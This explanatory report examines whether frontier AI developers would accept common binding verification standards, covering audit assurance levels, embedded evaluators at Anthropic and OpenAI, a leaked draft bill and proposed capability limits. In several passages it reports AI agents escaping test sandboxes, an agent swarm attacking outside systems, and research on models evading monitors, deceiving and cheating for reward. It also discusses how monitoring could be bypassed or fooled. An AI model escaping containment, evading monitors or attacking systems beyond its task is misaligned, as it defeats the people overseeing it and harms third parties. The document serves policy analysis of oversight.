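# Would frontier AI developers accept common verification standards that bind their own systems?

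## What accepting a binding standard would involve

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Most of what outsiders know about the safety of these systems comes from the companies, which write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide what to publish. Several now say that outsiders should check their work. It is less clear whether they would accept a check that applied equally to their rivals, covered the systems they use in-house, and carried penalties.

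A verification standard is a written rule on what a developer must show about its systems, to whom, and how somebody checks the claim. A standard is common if its requirements are the same for every developer it covers. It is binding if failing to meet it has a consequence that the developer cannot waive, such as a fine, a blocked release or the loss of insurance.

### From training to release

Developers collect and clean data, train a model on it with very large amounts of computing power, and then fine-tune the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Testing, release and monitoring come later, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, notes that the stages often overlap. Developers also use unfinished models internally. They save snapshots during training, test them, and use the promising ones to write code, help with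 experiments and generate training data for later models.

Anthropic staff had been using versions of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, for six weeks when the company's *System Card* (2026) reported the model's test results and background. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, and the card is dated 7 April, when the company was offering the model only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. According to the card, early signs in training worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, which it had never done before.

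The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning episodes were discovered during monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review had ended, and that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. An inspector who examined only the final version would have seen a much improved model. The public knows about the earlier versions because Anthropic wrote about them.

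Internal systems are the models that a developer trains, tests or uses inside the company, whether or not it releases them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this leaves out models that do sensitive work in-house and are also on sale. The wider definition is safer for a verification standard, because under the narrower one a developer could take its own use of a model out of scope by selling a version of it.

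The same model can carry different risks inside the company and outside it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to read private code or start training runs. Customers, researchers and journalists can notice when a public product misbehaves, but outsiders learn that an internal system has misbehaved only if the company tells them or the harm itself gets out, as it did when AI agents escaped company tests in 2026. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research could plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the next model's training data. The concern grows with recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build successive generations of more capable AI systems.

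Rules that apply at release don't cover internal use. Kwon and Casper found that a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, had no means of enforcement against systems kept inside the company. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, address internal use and require quarterly summaries about it. But neither law defines key trigger terms such as "extensively", specifies which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports, or provides for independent verification.

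### Four activities that go by the name of oversight

Publishing a safety policy is the least demanding of the four. The developer writes down which risks it watches for and what it will do about them, and outsiders can compare the text with what they can see of the company's later conduct. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Cooley, classes the California and New York laws and parts of the European Union's AI Act as disclosure rules of this kind.

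Testing a model means giving it tasks and measuring what it does, for instance whether it can write a working cyberattack. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. It also reports that most outside testers get no more access than an ordinary user. Even a well-equipped tester learns about only one version of one model, and very little about whether the company follows its own rules.

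An external auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Illinois has written such audits into law with SB 315. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the audit report must assess the developer's internal controls. The developer sends a redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency, and publishes a redacted copy with a summary. The developer makes the redactions itself, on grounds that include trade secrets and cybersecurity.

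Incident reporting rules require developers to tell an authority or the public about a safety or security failure within a set time. Kwon and Casper give the limit as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The report comes after the failure, and for internal systems it depends on the developer noticing the failure.

A company that welcomes one of these may not welcome the others. Publishing a policy leaves it in control of nearly everything, while an audit may give outsiders access to its staff and records.

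### Four questions and five degrees of acceptance

Standards with similar names can place very different burdens on a company. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. Is the standard the same for all developers?
2. Does it reach internal systems?
3. Who chooses and pays the checker?
4. What follows from failure?

A law can impose the same requirement on every developer and still hold each one to a different standard. As DLA Piper reads the text, the Illinois audit appears to concern how well a developer implements its own safety framework, so a company with a modest framework has less to implement. Brundage and colleagues describe the same weakness in existing regulation generally, which requires companies to have some policy but has few rules about what the policy must contain.

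A company that hires and pays its own checker could hire a more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues list other sources of payment, including insurers, a pool of money that a regulator administers, and a levy on the industry. They don't yet recommend any of these because there is little evidence on how well they work.

An evaluator can depend on developers for more than money. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents in-house. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes access to each company's most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the company monitors them. The four competitors went through much the same process, and none had the right to veto the published report, but each could have withdrawn silently until it approved the release of its non-public information.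 METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected which redactions it contested, and that it held back some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A bad finding carried no penalty, and by the fourth question the exercise was voluntary, though with unusually good access.

A company can accept a standard to different degrees. It can endorse outside checks in an essay or a speech, which takes little effort and commits it to no particular rule. It can sign a pledge, as developers did in the White House accord of September 2026, which led to a promise of outside audits. It can adopt a practice on its own, as Anthropic did with its 24-hour review, which it designed and can drop. It can support a law, which would bind its competitors too. Or it can comply even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, for instance by giving an auditor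 a document it would rather withhold or by delaying a launch because of a finding.

A company can reach one of these degrees without having reached the ones before it. Brundage and colleagues observe that audits always have some cost, so a developer that submits to them alone may lose ground to one that does not. A company could therefore sincerely want a law that requires audits but decline to submit to them before its competitors do. Another might have good practices but oppose any law that required it to keep them. Costly compliance is the best guide to how a company would behave under a binding standard, but there is little of it to observe in AI because laws that require audits are so new. The other four degrees are weaker evidence, and a company's record on one of them is a poor substitute for its record on another.

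### The frontier AI auditing proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) details what an auditor would do at a frontier AI company. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI and then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits. AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute does not mainly aim to conduct audits itself, though it plans some pilots. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, none of whom lists a frontier developer as an affiliation, and its proposal does not commit any company to anything.

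The paper defines an audit as a rigorous third-party assessment that verifies a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. The assessment must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information", which most of today's testing lacks. It covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms that grow out of people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence.

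The paper argues for auditing the whole company, not just its models, because an auditor can be right about the thing examined and wrong about the company. It describes four ways this can happen. The auditor may study the flagship product but not a riskier internal model. The product may change after the audit, through a new tool or a looser filter, even though the underlying model stays the same. Parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat helps with them as part of a larger automated system. And a company may guard its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a thief can reach them.

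One proposal is for auditors to examine three things together: the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and the way the company makes decisions. Hardware is included because large training runs use a great deal of computing power, so an auditor who can account for the chips has a way to notice a model the company hasn't disclosed.

Audits also vary in how much confidence they justify. Financial auditors distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that an auditor without a minimum level of access can offer only limited assurance. The company's decision about access therefore restricts how much assurance the auditor can give. Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

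| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
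| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, sample logs, computing records, interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
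| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

The top and bottom levels in the table differ largely in how much the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, while at AAL-4 the auditor assumes that the company may be cheating. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this possibility as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. The top level is designed with arms control in mind, and the proposal suggests that the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

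The paper recommends AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its cost estimates, described as very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. These sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A developer with doubts about AAL-3 is more likely to be worried about the access auditors would get than about cost, and perhaps also about the rule that someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor at this level.

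NetChoice, a technology trade association, raised a more basic objection when it opposed a bill that would require audits. It argued that there are no recognised standards for what such an audit should assess, and no system for certifying auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes much of this. It says that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist, and it puts the specialised workforce at only a few hundred people. It concludes that governments and the industry should build an accreditation scheme and a body to oversee the auditors. The shortage is a good argument against requiring AAL-3 everywhere immediately, but a weaker one against requiring AAL-1, because early examples of AAL-1 already exist.

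### One claim at the lowest and highest levels

Suppose a developer claims that "this unreleased model is used only under monitoring". An auditor has to check each part of that claim separately. "This model" may exist in a dozen snapshots and variants. "Monitoring" might mean that software reads every action as it happens, or that somebody looks through a sample of logs once a week. "Only" is the hardest part to verify, because it means that no unmonitored use took place anywhere in the company.

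An AAL-1 auditor would spend a few weeks reading the company's description of its monitoring, interviewing the people who run it and querying the model. The auditor might catch an obvious gap, such as a monitoring policy that doesn't cover the model. If all went well, the auditor could report that the company says it monitors every use, that its documents describe a system for doing so, and that nothing in the audit contradicted this. The claim that the model runs only with monitoring would still rest on the company's statement. If a research team were running a second copy with the monitor switched off, the auditor would probably never hear of it.

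At AAL-4, auditors would start from the hardware. Using logs that the company could not secretly alter and a record of what its chips were doing, they could match each run of the model to a monitoring record and look for unexplained computing work. They would also make unannounced visits, interview staff, offer rewards to whistleblowers, and attack their own checking system to see if it could be fooled. They could then report that they found no unmonitored use and that they would have detected a hidden copy of any significant size on the company's machines, but they could not rule out that someone had taken the weights off site on a USB stick.

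Neither report would be much use if the monitor did not work, so the auditor has to test the monitor too. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how they stress-test their safeguards, including whether they have tried to make a model evade its monitors, and how long models run without human steering. They cite a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An AAL-1 audit could include a limited version of this exercise today. No one could carry out the full AAL-4 check when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, but they thought it might become possible in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

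## Anthropic's proposals and its outside evaluators

Anthropic asked for stricter rules as 2026 went on. In June it proposed mandatory outside testing and giving the government power to block dangerous models. In September it offered to let evaluators work inside the company, and in November it called for limits on how fast companies may use AI to build better AI. Anthropic had also privately shown congressional offices a draft bill, which leaked to the press in October, and safety advocates accused the company of lobbying for less than it asked for in public.

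### The June framework

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly campaigned for disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why it had not asked for more. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thought the risks had arrived and gave Mythos Preview's effect on cybersecurity as the main example. Amodei argued that regulators should treat frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft.

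Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks and to protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The tester could be a public agency, or a private body that the government authorises and inspects.

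Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarizes the framework that accompanies the essay of the same title. The rules would cover models that took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Fines would depend on global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. A law like this would impose common, binding standards on the developers it covers.

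The summary is vaguer about how far the checks would go. Amodei's essay calls for third-party testing, but under the summary's proposal, at least one independent evaluator, hired by the developer, would review the developer's own tests and risk reports. The blocking power applies to "deployment", which may or may not include use inside the company. This matters especially for automated research, most of which happens on internal systems.

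Anthropic also opposed preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Even then, it wanted preemption to be "surgical", leaving states free to regulate everything outside the safety functions that the federal law covered.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting a team of them and called on governments to make other frontier companies do the same (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He had two new concerns: AI was speeding up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident.

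The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. They were the first step in a plan to slow, or "pace", AI development. The next step was common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments. Companies are unlikely to trust a rival's promise to slow down if no outsider can check whether the rival is keeping it.

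The first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced on 18 September that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share would be at least $200 million a year, dozens of times what Brundage and colleagues estimated for the most demanding audits. Much of the money may go to training staff and building tools, but cost evidently does not prevent deeper checks.

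Anthropic pays Accenture to serve as its outside evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company acknowledged, when it announced this arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it another reason, besides the fee, to avoid a damaging report.

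Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some material would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators could see that material and tell the public what they concluded. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and holding early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

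*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese report, says METR's six-member team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. But Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The same article quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioning that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A common standard would especially need repeatable tests, since nobody can compare two companies if each evaluator improvises.

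*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff to supervise Anthropic and no authority over the company that the company could not revoke. The banking comparison fails on the second point, because bank supervisors get their power from the law and the bank cannot remove them. Amodei has asked governments to make embedding compulsory, which would deal with that objection, but until a law passes, Anthropic can end the arrangement.

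### What METR could publish

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research.

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

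A reader can therefore learn what METR concluded but cannot retrace most of the reasoning. In the exercise with four companies earlier in the year, METR reported that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. More of the important information may have been redacted this time because details of how a company speeds up its research are among its most valuable secrets. They are also what the public most needs to know about if recursive self-improvement is a serious danger. A law could entitle a public authority to see the unredacted report, but the Illinois law does not.

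### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's September essay almost at once, promising on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would start work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two of the assessors published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

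| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); probably also a test of its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the selected run |
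| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks on site; findings for the company and the public |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

These investigations are serious and reach models and training records that the public never sees. But each assessor gets only the access its assignment needs, while an employee can pursue a concern across teams. Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, which may discourage employees from reporting problems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale,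 told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all.

Apollo's terms for publication are better than its terms for access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

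OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Even so, it had not delivered what Altman promised by the end of November. Mowshowitz agreed, though he welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its White House accord commitments without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

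*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice, recruits and customers prefer it, and competitors copy it to keep up. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down. OpenAI's pilot partly fits this theory, since Altman made his promise soon after Anthropic made its own. But the White House accord came between Altman's promise and the pilot, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI was responding to Anthropic or to the accord. OpenAI's pilot is also more limited, giving METR access to a single training run, while Anthropic gives it broad access. Because the terms differ, METR's reports won't show which company is safer.

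### The leaked bill

On 16 October, the day after Anthropic announced METR's access, Politico published the confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the proposals in the June framework, which it does resemble. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. They would have to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

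The draft's blocking power was narrower than the one proposed in June's public summary, which covered models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Under the draft, the government could stop a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. This list omits automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework.

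Politico pointed out that the wording resembled California's AI laws, including SB 53. But a threshold like this in SB 53 affects what a company has to report, while in Anthropic's draft it would have determined when the government could act. The sums are not especially high for a technology that Amodei thinks could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and "imminent" is the more demanding condition. If a model could help somebody develop a weapon over the next two years, a company's lawyers could argue that the danger is not imminent.

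The preemption clause made this worse, because it could have removed the states' power to step in where the federal government could not. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, thought some of the language was intended to stop states from blocking dangerous AI deployments. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) includes this among nine criticisms Calvin made of the company. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it already was. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and was not sure it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

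Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft put the June framework into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to see how it would look. The company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices. It did not contain everything Anthropic wanted, and the ideas about pacing were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepted that nobody's opening bill contains everything they want, but worried that Anthropic had offered Congress such a weak starting point. By 20 October the company had promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

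### The November principles and the December reply

Amodei's second essay on pacing, published in November, proposes five elements for legislation:

1. risk assessment requirements;
2. testing and auditing;
3. embedded evaluators;
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
5. pacing the frontier of AI.

Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards voluntarily following this framework, and hopes to formalise them over time. The embedded evaluators were already at work, while the speed limit would be newer and probably more burdensome. He later described the speed limit as a waiting period and the fifth element as holding models back on safety grounds. Both would restrict what a developer does with its internal systems, which the June proposal had barely addressed.

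Amodei had changed his position on preemption. In June, Anthropic would have accepted a federal ceiling on some safety rules if the federal law was strong enough. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He also opposed any weakening of liability, so a company that obeyed the new rules could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

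Critics still doubted that Anthropic would lobby for what its chief executive wrote. Amodei replied to one of them at length on X on 7 December, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a full translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would support the five elements, with federal law mainly as a floor. He said the leaked text was a quick attempt to formalise the June framework after some congressional offices had asked for it, and that he had told the team to go ahead because he wanted to show that the company was serious. He conceded that the text was too broad on preemption and that the team should not have packaged it to look like a complete bill. He also wrote that he had not read it himself, and that he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington if it had been a real push for legislation.

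EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that the team had gone beyond its intended task. In the full text, Amodei also accepted final responsibility for the mistakes.

Amodei's explanation is plausible, but it does not fully answer the charge. He maintained that what Anthropic had advocated in every setting matched what it had published. Yet the company had said publicly that preemption should be surgical, and he conceded that the text it gave to Congress was too broad. Congressional staff had no way of knowing that he hadn't read it. Because the company did not expect the public to see the draft, it is useful evidence of how Anthropic would behave in negotiations over a binding standard. But it is only one document, and by Amodei's account the company put much more effort into fighting earlier attempts at preemption.

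Calvin also objected that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework," written to supplement its main safety policy, contained nothing binding about internal deployment. Amodei replied in October that the company needed the flexibility. An audit against the framework alone would reveal little about how Anthropic uses its models in-house.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for instance by getting rules that keep competitors out or by gaining influence over its supervisors. Anthropic's critics have accused it of both. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down.

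The June framework would do little to keep out small competitors, because a start-up would be exempt until it earned $500 million from AI or spent $1 billion on research and development, and a company of that size could easily afford an audit. The proposals to slow development are more open to suspicion. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company had to slow down equally, the leader would stay in front. A fixed limit on how capable models may be would instead stop the leader first and let the others catch up. Whether the charge of regulatory capture holds for these proposals therefore depends on details that nobody had settled by early December.

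Influence over supervisors is the more serious problem. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw. Bass (2026) went further in a post on X, claiming that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" because the foundation behind many of its funders owns several billion dollars of Anthropic stock. This is an overstatement, since even by his account the money comes from an investor in Anthropic, not the company itself, and his post is weak evidence for the figures. But an evaluator whose funders would lose money from a bad finding does have a conflict of interest, though a less direct one than Accenture's.

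Like METR, Transluce has such ties. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It took no money from the companies themselves. The policy follows an AI Evaluator Forum standard that requires evaluators to publish rules on conflicts of interest. Disclosure lets readers judge the risk, but it doesn't make the funding more independent.

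Amodei responded briefly in December. While working on a California bill in 2024, he had read public choice theory, the economics of how officials and interest groups pursue their own interests, to see whether the accusation held up. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that the way critics applied the idea to AI regulation made almost no sense, though he did not give his reasons. In October he had offered a different defence, listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial but thought that circumstances had forced several of the decisions.

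These sacrifices are some evidence of good faith, but they are little help in judging whether a particular rule is good. The published proposals are hard to read as an attempt at regulatory capture, because they would expose Anthropic to large fines and a government veto. The leaked draft looks worse, because it would have let companies pay their own evaluators, set a high bar for blocking a model, and limited the states. These terms would have helped Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic, so if the draft was an attempt at capture, it was on behalf of the whole frontier industry.

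### Would the courts make a regulator stricter?

In the December reply, Amodei gave an example of a position that looks self-serving but, he believes, is not. The position is that a law should make an agency follow a uniform procedure and defend its decisions, for instance in court, rather than give it open discretion to block any model. He argued that an agency with open discretion, though it sounds tougher, may become more relaxed about what it approves because nobody forces it to work in a disciplined way. An agency that has to explain itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous, and often stricter as a result. He admitted that Anthropic was not free of bias, but asked critics not to dismiss the argument for that reason.

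An agency that expects to defend its decisions needs evidence, so it has a reason to run proper tests and apply the same criteria to everyone. An agency with open discretion could approve a favoured company's model and delay a rival's without saying why. Anthropic has particular reason to worry about this, since Amodei believes its campaigning for regulation has already led parts of the government to treat it with hostility.

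Companies have more reason to sue the agency than the public does. A developer whose model the agency blocks has billions of dollars at stake and will go to court. If the agency wrongly approves a model, the people harmed may not find out until much later. An agency that has to defend only its refusals has an incentive to approve. Amodei's argument is much stronger if the agency must also give reasons for its approvals and outsiders can challenge them. He offered no examples of agencies that became stricter under court review.

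The leaked draft that Amodei's staff gave to Congress put the burden of proof on the government, which would have had to establish an imminent risk. Without that evidence, the model could have been released. An aircraft manufacturer, by contrast, must show that a new design is safe before it can carry passengers. Amodei's comparison with aviation suggests a law that puts the burden on the developer in the same way. Such a law could still allow companies to appeal to the courts.

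## OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that frontier developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become. Amodei had asked for something similar in the last of his five elements, but OpenAI also suggested a way to measure whether a developer had reached a limit. Four days later Anthropic published its own figures on that measure and explained why it thought the measure was inadequate.

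### Limits relative to people

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman signed with the company's president, Greg Brockman, sets out two principles. The first is that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, becomes relative to people. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before its models pass each capability threshold.

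Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably tries to do what people want, might be too far beyond human understanding to control. OpenAI's statement therefore goes further than most safety rules, which accept a powerful model as long as it behaves well. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

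The first threshold would depend on monitorability, which is how well people can still follow what a model is doing. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement does not give a number for this threshold, name anyone to check that developers respect it, or say what would happen to a developer that didn't. The statement also has no timetable, and OpenAI did not announce that any rival had agreed. Downes (2026) calls the statement a fancy way of saying there are no limits, in a commentary with the same title as the statement, *People must remain in control of the future*.

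That fairly describes a limit without a number. Still, the proposal has one advantage over rules that apply at release. A model's capability comes from its training, so a limit on capability would presumably cover a model that the company kept for itself. On the four questions that distinguish one standard from another, OpenAI's limits would be the same for everyone and would cover internal systems, but the proposal names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty for violations.

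Chinese rivals may be the hardest to persuade. A commentary that 虎嗅网 republished as *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) rejected an earlier OpenAI call for a slowdown. It argued that a country that is behind will never catch up if it slows down, and that audits and mandatory standards turn the leaders' position into law. The first argument applies to a limit on speed but is weaker against a fixed ceiling, which the leading companies would reach first.

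### The September pause

OpenAI says that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models because an agent had broken out of a training sandbox, a closed environment that a model is not supposed to leave. Constantin quotes the company as saying it did this "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI concludes that developers need shared rules, because otherwise a cautious company falls behind those that carry on.

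A costly pause is stronger evidence than an essay that OpenAI would accept limits, but the public has only OpenAI's account of it, and OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when to resume. Its embedded assessors arrived two months too late to confirm what happened. Under a common standard, outsiders would have to be able to verify that training had stopped, and rivals would want to know what OpenAI had to demonstrate before resuming.

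### From Pachocki's essay to a company position

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for holding back in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 6 September. He describes modern AI as something that developers grow more than they design, and do not fully understand. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, quotes Pachocki's "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. Pachocki promised that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, but thought this would not be enough.

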